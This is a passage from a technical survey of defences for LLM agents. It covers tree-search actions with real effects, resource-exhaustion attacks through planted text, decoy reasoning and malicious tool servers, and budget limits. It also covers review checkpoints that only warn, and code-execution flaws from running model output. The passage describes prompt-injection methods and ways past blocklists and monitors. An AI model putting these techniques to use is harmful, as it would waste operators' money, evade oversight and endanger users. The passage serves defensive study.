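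Koh and colleagues suggest building safety rules into the evaluator to prevent dangerous actions, but their agent carries out an action before the evaluator scores the resulting page, so the rules would usually run too late. The evaluator could stop the agent from continuing after a purchase, but to prevent the purchase itself, the rule has to run before the agent clicks.

Chrome applies several rules of this kind. Its agent needs the user's permission before it visits a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks. It can use a web address written by the model only if the address is known and public, because an invented one could carry private data to an attacker. Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use for a task, though a model makes part of that decision. The agent tries to pause for confirmation before making purchases or sending messages, but this is less certain than a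 fixed rule.

Some search agents try to recognise irreversible actions themselves. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) treats most button clicks and Enter key presses as potentially destructive, but exempts buttons with labels such as "back" or "search". The agent explores safer actions before risky ones. After each action, it checks the browser's network traffic for requests that usually change data on a server. If it finds one, it discards the old search tree and starts again from the current page.

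This makes search more reliable on ordinary sites, but it is weak protection against an attacker. A malicious site can label a harmful button "search", and the network check finds the change only after it has happened. When the list of possible actions becomes too long, the program keeps only the destructive action with the highest score, and a corrupted evaluator could give that score to the attacker's action.

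### Exploring without real effects

In the worked example, the 54% was the chance that a harmful step would appear among the candidates. If the agent has to carry out each candidate to score it, 54% is also the chance that it does something harmful. Even a perfect evaluator can't prevent this, because it rejects the branch only after the order has been placed or the email sent.

Attack success rates can miss this harm. Wu and colleagues checked the site and the agent's answer at the end of each run, so an action the agent tried and then reversed would not count as a successful attack, even though on a live site the seller might already have received the order.

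One solution is to predict what an action would do. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) introduced WebDreamer, an agent that uses a language model to describe the likely result of each action, then scores the descriptions. Only the chosen action reaches the website. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, notes that such predictions can also screen actions the agent has already proposed.

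The predictions can be wrong in ways an attacker can exploit. In *False Prophets*, Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) tested two models built to simulate a computer's command line, Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model. On 700 short scripts designed to be hard to predict, the models predicted the exact output 48% and 23% of the time. In one example, a script deletes the contents of a folder whose location is stored in a setting. In the simulation, the setting exists, but on the real machine it is missing, so the script deletes system programs.

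A wrong output does not always mean that the simulator would approve something dangerous, so the error rates overstate the security risk. But both models tended to predict that scripts would finish normally. For 75 scripts that ran out of time or memory, they predicted the correct exit code in 49% and 1% of cases. Qwen-AgentWorld resisted most instructions hidden in scripts, correctly predicting the output of 96% of the scripts containing them, compared with 55% for Meta's model. Imgrund and colleagues know of no public agent that relies on such a simulator.

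For work on files and code, an isolated copy is more dependable than a prediction. In *Fork, Explore, Commit*, Wang and Zheng (2026) built a file system that gives each branch its own version of the files. It copies a file only when a branch changes it, and creating a branch takes less than 350 microseconds. When one branch wins, the system applies that branch's changes to the original files and invalidates the other branches. Wang and Zheng also propose a Linux feature that would keep each branch's running programs separate and stop them when the branch ends.

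Isolation prevents damage from rejected branches, but a corrupted evaluator can still choose a harmful branch, so the program has to check the chosen branch's changes before applying them. Copying files does not stop a branch from sending emails, making payments or sending data over the network. During the search, the executor should block these actions or send them to a test service. After the search, it should perform only those in the chosen branch that pass its checks.

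## Limits on branches, steps and spending

A search that runs in isolated copies can avoid outside effects, but the operator still pays for every step. Some attackers want only to increase that cost. They plant text that makes an agent do extra work, often without changing its final answer, so checking the answer doesn't reveal the attack. Developers can respond by limiting how many branches the agent explores, how many steps it takes and how much it spends.

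### Persuading an agent to continue

The early attacks were simple. In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) added an instruction to the user's message that told the agent to repeat its last action many times. They called this malfunction amplification, because agents already got stuck in loops by accident. The share of failed tasks rose from 15.3% to 59.4% on simulated agents running GPT-3.5, and from 9.1% to 32.1% with GPT-4. The attack was much weaker when the instruction came from outside the user's message. On a working email agent, it succeeded 90% of the time in the user's message and 20% of the time in an email that the agent read. On an agent that analysed data files, the corresponding rates were 85% and zero.

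Later attacks make the extra work look like part of the task. A ReAct agent usually decides for itself when it has finished, based on a context that includes tool results. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ten kinds of planted text meant to influence that decision, including false progress scores, invented rules requiring more checks, and praise that urges the agent to go on. The researchers tested them on eight models, using simulated tool results and 60 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require several tools. On average, the agents took 2.33 times as many steps as they did without an attack.

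According to the paper's text, GPT-4o was the most affected model, at 3.06 times, and Gemini 3 Pro the least, at 1.72. Its results table gives a wider range, from 1.31 for GLM-5 to 3.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The table is probably right, since its averages match the individual results beside them.

An automated version of the attack, which profiled the model and then wrote text for each task, raised the average to 3.57 times and the highest single result to 25 times. In one example, the agent had to find the two ASEAN countries whose capitals are furthest apart, which normally took about six steps. Generic planted text raised this to seven, but text that set out a plausible plan for comparing the capitals and confirming the distances raised it to 24. The agent spent 17 of those steps searching one website after another for a table of distances, then gave the same answer as in the shorter run.

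The automated attacker had up to 20 rounds of three tries at each task, so it would need a copy of the agent to practise on. It made the agent take at least twice as many steps in 86.3% of the combinations of model and task. The best fixed text for each model did so in 71.7%, so an attacker who cannot practise may still succeed fairly often.

### Long calls and repeated charges

An attacker can also waste computing power within a single step. *OVERTHINK* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) hid decoy problems, such as long calculations, in pages that a reasoning model used to answer a question. The planted text gave the model a reason to solve the decoy and leave it out of its answer. With the decoys, OpenAI's o1 used 46 times as many reasoning tokens on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, and 13 times as many on FreshQA, a set of factual questions. Its accuracy did not fall on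 either set.

The factor was 46 for SQuAD and 13 for FreshQA mostly because o1 normally needed about 160 tokens for a SQuAD question and 570 for a FreshQA one. The decoy added roughly 7,000 tokens in both cases. Newer models have not become more resistant. Claude Fable 5 used about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,700 for Claude 3.7. Decoys also worked on coding agents, which used up to 12.7 times as many reasoning tokens, though their code still passed every test.

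In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) moved the attack to the tool itself. Their attacker runs a tool server, which receives the agent's calls and returns results. The server requires the agent to make a series of calls, each containing a long, useless sequence. If the agent shortens the sequence, the server requests it again. Only then does the server return the correct result, and the agent finishes its task.

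Across six models and two sets of tasks, the attack multiplied output tokens by 65 to 658 and energy use by about 100 to 560. Other work on the same hardware ran at about half its usual speed. The agents made the long calls and still completed the task in 76% to 96% of cases. Monitors that read the whole exchange flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, probably because they looked for unsafe or off-task content and the calls appeared to be a necessary procedure. The experiment used a simulated agent and tasks that needed only one tool, so the increases could differ in a real product.

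A long tool result can cost money more than once. Unless the program trims the context, every later model call reads the result again and the provider charges for it again, though often at a discount. Attacks that exploit such charges are known as denial-of-wallet attacks. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for the growth. If the first call reads P tokens and each tool result adds T, then N model calls read a total of

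N × P + [N(N − 1) / 2] × T

tokens. With P = 2,000 and T = 1,000, ten calls read 65,000 tokens and 20 calls read 230,000. Doubling the number of calls therefore multiplies the input by about 3.5.

In one set of tests, the most extreme session read 14,293 times as many tokens as its first call. At list prices, the most expensive attack session cost $3.40, while no harmless session cost more than $0.025. Attack sessions at that price would be a serious loss for a service that runs thousands of sessions a day.

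### The size of a tree search

Tree-of-thoughts can become expensive without any attacker. Suppose the generator proposes five candidates from each state and the search has four levels. If the program keeps them all, it generates

5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 steps

If it keeps the best three at each level, the first level still has five candidates, but each later level has only 3 × 5 = 15:

5 + 15 + 15 + 15 = 50 steps

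Evaluating the candidates takes additional model calls. Yao and colleagues scored each candidate three times in the number puzzle described earlier, and the last column of the table uses the same number.

| Candidates kept per level | Steps generated | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | 50 | 150 |
| 5 | 80 | 240 |
| All | 780 | 2,340 |

The number of model calls can be smaller, because one call can propose several candidates. Even so, Yao and colleagues estimate that tree search can generate 5 to 100 times as many tokens as chain-of-thought.

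A fixed limit on the number of branches kept holds even if planted text corrupts the scores. The attacker may change which three candidates survive, but the search still generates 50 steps. If the search instead keeps every candidate above a certain score, text that raises all the scores would stop it from pruning anything, and the total could return to 780 steps. A program that prunes by a score threshold therefore needs a separate cap on the total number of steps.

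### What each limit bounds

No single limit covers all these attacks.

| Limit | What it bounds | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Step cap | Model turns and tool calls | Very long reasoning within one step |
| Token limit per call | The length of one response | Many calls, each within the limit |
| Token or money budget per task | The total cost | Wasted work that stays within the budget |
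| Time limit | How long the agent occupies the hardware | Expensive branches that run in parallel |
| Repeated-state detection | Loops that return to the same point | Loops that change slightly each time |
| External test for completion | Work after the task is finished | Tasks that the attacker keeps unfinished |

To set a token limit on reasoning, the program has to decide how much reasoning a question needs. If the model decides this after reading a web page, the page can influence the decision. Kumar and colleagues suggest basing the limit on the user's question alone, but they did not test this.

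Repeated-state detection looks for a lack of progress. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests checking whether the last three outputs or file states are identical, or whether an agent's edits to its code are shrinking towards zero. This would catch an agent that repeats one action, as in the 2024 attack. It would be less reliable against the search for distances between capitals, because the agent kept changing its queries and websites. It would probably also miss the malicious tool server's attack, since every valid call advanced a counter.

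With an external test for completion, the agent no longer decides when to stop. For example, a program can stop a coding agent as soon as its code passes a fixed set of tests. Xu and colleagues propose a separate module that checks progress against objective criteria, but they have not tested one. Their results offer some indirect support for the idea. Planted text that imitated an official requirement multiplied the number of steps by 3.58 on technology questions but by only 1.68 on maths questions, where the agent could check its own result more easily.

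Many tasks have no such test. A program can confirm that an answer names two countries, but it cannot confirm that they are the right two without doing the research. A completion test also does not help against the malicious tool server, because the agent still lacks the result it needs. In that case, only a budget or a decision to stop using the tool limits spending.

The program also has to apply each limit to the whole loop. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed that 47 of them contained loops without an effective limit, 68 in total. Popular agent libraries offer step caps, but developers sometimes omit them, set them badly or put them outside the part that repeats. In one project, the loop continued as long as the model kept generating web search requests. The scan found problems in fewer than 1% of projects,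 but it could detect only those visible in the source code, so the true share may be higher.

A tree search needs one budget for all its branches. If every branch or retry gets a new budget, an attacker can increase the total budget by causing more branches or retries.

### What limits cannot prevent

Limits give an agent fewer chances to do harm, but they do not make its first action safe. An agent limited to three steps can send a customer's records to an attacker in the first one. In Rashidi's experiment, lowering the turn limit from five to three did not make text planted in the first tool's result less successful.

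The tree search has the same limitation. Assume again that each candidate has an independent 5% chance of being harmful, and that the agent must carry out each one to score it. Keeping three candidates per level lowers the expected number of harmful actions from 39 to 2.5, but the chance of at least one is still 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). That chance is already 23% after the first five candidates, before any pruning.

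Separate caps on risky actions limit the damage more directly. A bookshop could allow one refund per conversation, however many steps the agent takes. That refund would still have to pass the checks inside the tool.

A budget can also help an attacker who wants to stop the agent from working. Planted text that would otherwise run up the bill can instead use up the budget, which may leave the user's task unfinished. Zhou and colleagues found that tight caps on tokens and tool calls limited the cost of their attack but did not reliably stop it, and the attack used as much of the budget as it could. An operator may still prefer an unfinished task to an unlimited bill.

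### The price of stopping early

Limits on branches can discard correct work as well as waste. Yao and colleagues tested tree-of-thoughts on 20 small crosswords, with at most 100 search steps for each. The program abandoned a branch when GPT-4 judged any remaining clue impossible to fill. GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct branches because it did not recognise rare or obsolete words.

Pruning still helped overall: the agent got 60% of words right and solved four crosswords with it, compared with 41.5% and one without it. But the search without pruning found correct solutions to four crosswords and failed to select three of them as its final answer. The pruned search could not solve three of those four crosswords within 100 steps. No attacker was involved, so ordinary mistakes by the evaluator are enough to make pruning miss correct solutions.

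Step caps have a similar drawback. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes 20 to 50 steps as typical for a hard cap. In the example about capitals, a cap of 50 would not have affected the attacked agent, while a cap of 20 would have stopped it four steps before it answered. On a longer legitimate task, the same cap could stop an agent making steady progress, perhaps after it had changed some files but not others. The program should therefore save the agent's work when it reaches a limit and let the user decide whether to pay for more.

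Trimming old tool results saves money, but the agent may need them later. Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested this with models from two providers. Keeping full results raised the average cost of a session by 21% to 36%. Deleting them saved that money, but the agents completed only two of 12 tasks that depended on earlier results. When ordinary code compressed the results instead, the agents completed ten with one provider and 11 with the other.

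### Evidence for setting limits

Zhang, Xia and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence on budgets. They combined limits on prompt size, context growth, repeated calls and total spending, and checked them before each new model call. The combination stopped all 41 recorded attacks under each of three settings. In live tests, it blocked all ten attack sessions and let all 20 harmless tasks finish. But the harmless tasks had only four steps each, so they provide little evidence of how often such limits would interrupt longer tasks.

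The study also shows why a spending limit needs to fit the task. An alarm set at $0.10, four times the cost of the most expensive harmless session, would have missed 18 of the 69 attack sessions with known costs. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but also stop more long tasks. Developers can start by recording the steps, tokens and time that ordinary tasks of each type need, then set limits somewhat above those figures. A single limit high enough for a week's bookkeeping would be too loose for a weather lookup.

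There is much less evidence on branch-pruning limits, and no published study appears to establish a pruning width that is safe across different tasks. In the number puzzle, keeping five candidates gave more correct answers than keeping one, but the test had no attacker. The right width probably depends on how reliable the evaluator is and what the branches can do. A developer can choose the width for accuracy and cost, provided the rules on actions would be strict enough even if the search kept only the attacker's branch.

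## Checkpoints that raise a warning but do not stop the agent

A checkpoint is a point in the reasoning process where the program checks text or an action before continuing. A binding check stops the action if it detects a problem, while an advisory check only logs a warning and lets the next step run. Many agents have advisory checks, but a strict rule on actions gives no protection if the agent can break it and continue.

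Some systems also use intermediate verdicts. Besides allowing or blocking an action, *MAS-Guard* (2026) can send the agent feedback so that it can correct itself, or pause the action until the user approves it. The feedback does not stop the agent, so an agent already following an attacker's text could ignore it. When several checks disagree, the program applies the strictest verdict, which avoids using another model to decide.

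### A checkpoint for each phase

| Phase | What fixed code can verify | What needs a model's judgement | How the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Login, length, format, imitated step labels | Whether the user is trying to misuse the agent | Outside text arrives later |
| Thought | Very little, such as whether it names a forbidden tool | Whether the agent has accepted an outsider's instruction | Sound reasoning can start from a false fact |
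| Proposed action | Tool, recipient, amount, permissions | Whether the action serves the request | A harmful action can fit the request |
| Tool result | Source, size, data types, a matching call in the log | Whether free text contains instructions | False facts need no instructions |
| Branch score | Valid range, no broken rule on the branch | Whether the branch deserves its score | Planted text or polished style raises the score |
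| Final answer | Format, links, patterns such as card numbers | Whether the evidence supports the answer | The agent has already acted |

Code and a model can together check a proposed action. In *ActGuard*, the agent predicts at each step which tools it will probably need next. If the agent then picks a different one, the program measures which passages in earlier tool results made that choice more likely. The program also searches those results for the call's arguments, because an attacker may change only the address an email goes to and not the tool. A second model reads the suspicious passages. If it confirms an injection, the program masks them and has the agent choose again. If it finds nothing malicious, an unexpected tool can still run, so the agent can change its approach.

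*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) describes a program that filters tool results and passes on only the data the agent expects. A date or a price leaves little room for an instruction, but an agent asked to summarize an email needs the whole text. In that case, the program shows the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the program rejects the text or removes the part that prompted the call. A false order date would probably not prompt a call, so it would pass this test.

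Models that score reasoning steps can miss basic errors. *Reward Under Attack* paired solutions to maths problems with unrelated questions, and one of the two models tested still gave mostly high scores. The paper also computed 100 tokens that raised a small model's average score for flawed solutions from 0.24 to 0.95. With a larger version of that model, the score reached at most 0.35.

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) checks the final reply together with the tool calls and results behind it, which provides much more evidence than the reply alone. It checks only once, because a check after every call would slow the agent down. The checker receives a copy of events as they happen but does not interrupt them, so it is only advisory for anything the agent has already done.

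Even checking every action can miss a staged attack, because each step can stay within the rules. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that systems that monitor running agents guarantee safety only for one step or a short sequence of steps.

### How much one checkpoint covers

*S³* (Xiao, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested checks at single phases on an agent that handled simulated household objects. Each task combined a harmless job with a dangerous one, such as pouring water on a television. The agent and its checker both ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

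| Phase checked | Attack success, injection in request | Attack success, injection in tool result | Harmless job done safely, injection in tool result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 54.8% | 45.2% |
| Request | 39.3% | 56.3% | 43.7% |
| Plan | 8.9% | 25.2% | 74.8% |
| Proposed action | 2.2% | 1.5% | 79.3% |
| Tool result | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The request check made no useful difference against injections in tool results, and the tool-result check did nothing against injections in requests. The action check stopped nearly all injections of both kinds, but its rules were written for the dangers in this benchmark, and Xiao and colleagues warn that it could do worse on unfamiliar ones. It also came late, and in about a fifth of runs with an injected tool result the agent did not complete the harmless job safely, probably because it had already abandoned that job for the attacker's.

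Xiao and colleagues then combined checks at six phases. When the checks only blocked, they stopped every attack in five of the six categories, but the agent finished the harmless job in at most 15% of runs. In the sixth category, the agent chose a safe action that went wrong as it ran, and blocking came too late. Adding a recovery step, which removed the dangerous content or repaired the damage, raised completion to between 98% and 100% in all six categories, so a binding check does not have to end the task.

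### Connecting the warning to a halt

Wang's September 2026 study of attacks on stored plans also measured the effect of letting a warning stop the agent. The same model wrote and reviewed each plan, and the attacker restored a harmful step after every revision. With the same reviewer and attacks, the program either logged the reviewer's warnings and continued or stopped at the first warning.

| Model | Attack success, warnings logged | Attack success, warnings stop the agent |
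|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.7% | 0.0% |
| Grok-4.3 | 41.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.7% | 0.0% |
| Grok-4 | 26.4% | 0.9% |
| Pooled set | 48.3% | 10.8% |

The pooled set is a separate group of about 200 runs per condition that also includes open-weight models, so its rates are not averages of the rows above. Wang attributes all of the pooled set's remaining 10.8% to open-weight models whose warnings never triggered a halt.

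The fall on the five closed models is good evidence that their reviewers had been detecting most of the successful attacks, but the program had not acted on their warnings. However, the figures do not show how many users got their task done, because every halted run counts as a failed attack and a halt here abandons the whole plan.

Across 50 harmless tasks on each of the five closed models, the program wrongly stopped only 4 of 250 runs (1.6%). In all four, the reviewer had objected to cautious wording in the plan, such as a step to verify the user's permission. Wang reports no false-alarm rate for the open-weight models.

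### Warnings that the program cannot read

The results were less consistent on other tasks. With 200 tasks instead of 50, stopping the agent on a warning cut the attack success rate to 1% or less on four of the five models, but only from 62.2% to 31.7% on Grok-4.3. Wang also ran the plan attacks on 27 tasks from AgentDojo.

| Model on AgentDojo | Attack success, warnings logged | Attack success, warnings stop the agent |
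|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.7% | 2.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.7% | 2.5% |
| Grok-4 | 76.8% | 47.3% |
| All three | 56.2% | 15.4% |

According to Wang, these failures occurred because both Grok models often wrote hedged reviews without a verdict the program could read. In 87% of Grok-4's AgentDojo runs, no review triggered a halt, compared with 34% on the original tasks. But a review that found nothing wrong would leave the same record as an unreadable warning, and the main experiment did not save the review text, so some of these failures may be attacks that the reviewer missed.

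One remedy is to restrict the reviewer's answers. *SafeHarness* (2026) requires a model to begin its reply with "safe", "unsafe" or "uncertain". An "uncertain" verdict triggers another check of whether the tool call came from the user's intent or from an injection. If the result is an injection, the program blocks the call and returns the agent to its last saved state.

*ConsisGuard* (2026) describes models that identify a violation in their reasoning but still give the verdict "safe". A program that reads only the verdict would let the action through.

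Developers also have to decide what happens when a check gives no clear verdict. In sample code from LangChain's *Guardrails*, a model is asked to label the final answer "SAFE" or "UNSAFE", and the code blocks the answer only if the model's reply contains "UNSAFE", so a reply such as "do not send this" would let the answer through. In OpenAI's library of safety checks, a check that fails to run counts by default as having found no violation, according to the library's *Quickstart*. A stricter setting raises an error instead. For security work, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises refusing an action if its review times out or becomes unavailable.

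Refusing by default is also risky, because an attacker who can confuse the reviewer can stop the agent from working. Wang trained a small model to decide whether a review should halt the agent. On artificial reviews that were hedged or self-contradictory, a keyword rule let 15.0% of attacks through, an untrained version of the model 2.6% and the trained version 0.7%. For one kind of ambiguous review, though, the trained model also stopped every harmless task. If the trained model's reply was unreadable, the program let the agent continue.

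### Stopping is available, but the defaults vary

Wang concludes that none of the five agent designs in the study stops on a warning by default. Wang also concludes that no deployed framework offers the required controls, but this is too strong for current software. Wang inspected LangChain 0.2.16 and AutoGen 0.2.38 and tested imitations of their loops. In these tests, stopping on a warning cut attack success from 83% to 31% and from 74% to 24%. LangChain's current documentation, which refers to version 1.3.2, describes checks that end a run and a pause for human approval before chosen tools are used. NVIDIA offers an add-on for LangChain agents that runs checks before and after every model call and can skip the call.

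OpenAI's agent software also halts when a check finds a violation. But according to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, checks on the user's input run alongside the agent by default, so the agent may already have used a tool before it halts. Developers can make the agent wait for these checks, which delays its start. Checks attached to tools cover the functions that developers write, but not the built-in tools for running commands, controlling a computer or editing files.

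A check can also stop a call without stopping the agent. By default, OpenAI's library of safety checks blocks the offending call and lets the agent explain the problem to the user. This preserves more of the user's task, but the agent could try another harmful call, so the check has to cover that call too.

### Testing the study's formula

Wang explains the main results with a formula. Let p_d be the chance that the reviewer detects a planted step, and p_e the chance that the program stops the agent after a detection. The attack success rate, ASR, should then satisfy

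ASR ≥ 1 − p_d × p_e

Wang estimates p_d at about 0.71. If every detection stops the agent, p_e is 1 and at least 29% of attacks should succeed. Only 10.8% succeeded in the pooled set, and at most 2% did on the five closed models. Wang counts a result below 29% as confirmation, but 29% is the formula's minimum, so the result contradicts the formula.

The formula also fails when the program only logs warnings. With p_e at zero, every attack should succeed, but only 48.3% did. Wang suggests that agents sometimes stop on their own. However, the formula allows a rate of 48.3% only if p_e is at least 0.73, which is hard to reconcile with Wang's conclusion that p_e is close to zero.

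The error is in assuming that every attack works unless the program stops it. A planted step can also fail because the model drops it or carries it out badly. If s is the chance that an unstopped attack works, then

ASR = s × (1 − p_d × p_e)

When the program only logs warnings, p_e is zero, so s is 0.483. When every detection stops the agent, the formula gives

0.483 × (1 − 0.71) ≈ 14%

This is near the observed 10.8% (95% confidence interval 7% to 15%). The correction was calculated from the rates published in Wang's paper and does not appear in the paper itself.

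The match is only rough. Wang defines detection as the chance of catching the step in a single review, but an agent could go through up to three. If the three reviews were independent, the expected success rate would be 0.483 × 0.29³, or about 1.2%, which is closer to the results for the closed models. But a reviewer that misses a step once is more likely to miss it again, and detection rates differ between models, so no single value of p_d will fit every row.

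The correction does not affect Wang's main conclusion. If p_e is zero, a better reviewer makes no difference, but once warnings do stop the agent, the reviewer's quality matters a lot. When Wang had open-weight models review their own plans, Gemma-3-12B let through about 14% of harmful steps on average, and R1-Llama-70B let through 97%. Wang suggests that training a model to reason may weaken its reviews, but R1-Qwen-32B, which was also trained to reason, let through only 13%.

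### An attacker who can edit the plan

The main experiment assumes the attacker can edit the agent's stored plan, which few attackers can do. Someone with that access might also be able to change the plan after its final review. A binding check would then help only if the program ran exactly the version the reviewer approved.

The study provides almost no evidence on whether stopping the agent helps against attacks through tool results. The success rate of these attacks fell from 1.8% to 0.9% when the program acted on warnings, a difference of one successful attack. The low rates may also depend on the tasks, since Wang reports 12.3% for the same kind of attack on AgentDojo. Stopping also cannot help if the reviewer accepts a false fact in a tool result and so raises no warning.

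Attackers who adapted their text to the defences weakened every single defence that Wang tested.

### Checks that identify what failed

A halt is more useful if the program can identify which part of the work to redo. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) proposes a ReAct agent with checks at three levels of its work. The idea comes from software engineering, where developers test individual parts, then the assembled system, then whether it meets the customer's requirements.

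| Level | What the check compares | Built for the pilot? |
|---|---|---|
| Step | One tool result with the step that requested it | Yes |
| Plan | The combined results with the plan's division into subtasks | No |
| Task | The final answer with the user's request | Yes |

In the design, one component does the work, another judges it, and ordinary code enforces the verdict. A rejection sends the agent back to the level that failed. After a fixed number of rejections, the agent declines to answer and names that level. The agent's memory would hold only accepted results and short records of what failed, so rejected reasoning would not stay in the context. Afoud and Wu have not built this memory yet.

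Each check starts with fixed code, which needs no model calls. In the pilot, this code tested whether an answer existed, whether it was a tool error and whether it had the right type, such as a person for a "who" question. A model could then check what the code could not, such as whether the evidence supported the answer.

The pilot made 47 runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on five questions that each required several searches. Plain ReAct answered none of them and kept going until it hit a step cap or the provider's token limit. With the fixed checks, the agent answered four of the five questions correctly and declined to answer the other. A second set of five runs exactly repeated these results.

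Hard-coded checks produced eight of the nine corrections in the pilot. The model judge produced the other by rejecting a placeholder that the agent had submitted as its answer. Afoud and Wu later caught the same error with three lines of code. The judge was the same small model that did the work, so the pilot does not show what a stronger judge could add.

Adding a planner to the checked agent reduced its score to one correct answer in ten runs. This count is puzzling because the paper also states that repeat runs gave identical results, which should make the number even. The agent had no plan-level check, and one failed run shows why that could matter. The question required the agent to find a man's birthplace, then an Italian navigator who had explored the coast of the birthplace's continent for England, and then the navigator's son, Sebastian Cabot. The agent found the birthplace, picked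 the wrong navigator and went on to James Cook. Every step check passed because each result existed, had an acceptable type and appeared in the retrieved text. A plan-level check might have detected that one subtask had produced a person when the next one needed a region.

The pilot cannot show that the checks caused the improvement, because the checked agents also had loop controls. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that one of these, which blocked identical repeated actions, may alone have prevented the endless searching. They did not test any attacks. A false name planted on a retrieved page would exist, have the right type and appear in the retrieved text, so the fixed checks would probably accept it.

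## When model output is run or displayed by other software

Checking that an answer exists and has the right type gives little protection if another program then runs that answer as code. OWASP classes this kind of failure as improper output handling, and researchers have found it in several widely used products. The CVE catalogue, a public list of software flaws, numbers each flaw, and most entries also have a severity score out of 10.

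### Reasoning steps that run as Python

Early language models were poor at arithmetic, so developers had the model write out a calculation and let ordinary software compute the result. LangChain's LLMMathChain did this for maths questions:

1. The user asks a question.
2. The program puts the question in a prompt, and the model turns it into a calculation.
3. The program takes the calculation from the model's reply and passes it to exec, a Python function that runs any code it receives.
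4. The result becomes the answer.

The danger lies in the third step. Wiz's *CVE-2023-29374* confirms that the program used exec to evaluate mathematical expressions. Exec can also read files and start other programs, so an attacker only had to get the model to write something other than a calculation. According to MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), prompt injection could run arbitrary code this way in LangChain versions up to 0.0.131. The flaw scored 9.8, and ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) links to a patch. Arithmetic needs only numbers, operators and a few functions, so a program can parse the calculation itself and reject everything else.

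In program-aided reasoning, the model writes its whole chain of steps as a short program, and an interpreter runs it to get the answer. LangChain's version, PALChain, came with ready-made prompts for maths problems and questions about coloured objects. OSV's *CVE-2023-36095* (2023) traces a code-execution flaw in both prompts to PALChain's use of exec. A malicious step can corrupt the answer in plain chain-of-thought, but in program-aided reasoning the interpreter also executes the step.

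The records differ on which versions are affected. NVD's *CVE-2023-38896*, from the US government's database, lists version 0.0.194 and earlier, while GitLab's *CVE-2023-38896* (2023) lists everything before 0.0.236. For developers who still run such old software, 0.0.236 is the safer cutoff.

### Why lists of forbidden code fail

Three years later, Flowise, a visual tool for building agents, had a similar flaw. Its CSV Agent answers questions about a spreadsheet by having a model write Python. According to GCVE's *Flowise* (2026), a copy of the security advisory, Flowise prompted the model to write only data operations and searched the resulting code for forbidden patterns before running it. It did not run the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what code can reach.

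Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which collects reports of software flaws, found that code could get past the patterns in Flowise 3.0.13. Anyone who could message the agent could then run commands on the server without logging in. An attacker who could log in did not need prompt injection. They could connect Flowise to their own server, which would return malicious code in place of a model's reply, so training the model to resist attacks would not help.

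Flowise fixed the flaw in version 3.1.0, and the advisory came out on 21 April 2026. Two days later, Flowise received a report of a second flaw, according to the timeline in Zero Day Initiative's *Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026). GitLab's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026) lists the tested version as 3.1.1, released after the first fix. The code again got past the list of forbidden patterns and ran without a sandbox. Flowise fixed this flaw in version 3.1.3.

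Software can run model output as code even when nobody asked the model to write any. Microsoft (2026) described such a flaw in Semantic Kernel, its library for building agents. The researchers built a hotel-search agent in which the model supplied only a city name. By default, the library inserted that name into a line of Python and ran the line to filter the hotels. As in SQL injection, a quotation mark in the value could end the city name and let the text after it run as code.

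Semantic Kernel's developers had anticipated this, so the library accepted only one kind of Python expression, rejected a list of dangerous names and removed Python's built-in functions. The researchers still got past these checks because the list left out several names and Python offers many routes to the same function. A single prompt then started a program on the computer running the agent. MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. The flaw affected agents that used the library's in-memory search with default settings.

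The fix, in version 1.39.4 of the Python package, relies mainly on lists of what the code may contain, such as comparisons, arithmetic and a few safe functions. Such lists are stronger than a blocklist because they reject anything the developers did not think of. A search by city could avoid the problem altogether by comparing the model's text with each hotel's city as plain data.

Filters on shell commands have the same weakness. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that the security company Adversa AI found ways past the filters in all but one of the agents it examined. The shell rewrites parts of a command before running it, so the command that ran was different from the one the filter had checked.

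*SoK*, Ali Dehghantanha and Sajad Homayoun's 2026 survey of attacks on agents, advises developers to treat the model as an untrusted code generator. It cites an earlier study that found 19 code-execution flaws in 11 agent frameworks. The survey concludes that input filters and similar guardrails stop only superficial attacks, and that isolation, strictly typed tools and human approval reduce the risk but do not remove it.

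An agent that analyses data may need to run general-purpose code. That code should run in a sandbox with only the files it needs, no passwords and preferably no network access. The code can still damage those files or return a false result, so the program should keep the originals and treat the result as untrusted.

### Saved data that turns into an object

Output can also become dangerous after the program has stored it. Serialisation converts data in a program's memory into a form that the program can save and later use to rebuild the data. LangChain serialises messages, logs and caches. It saves both plain data and objects that can act when the program rebuilds them, for example by contacting a service. LangChain gives saved objects a reserved marker to distinguish them from plain data.

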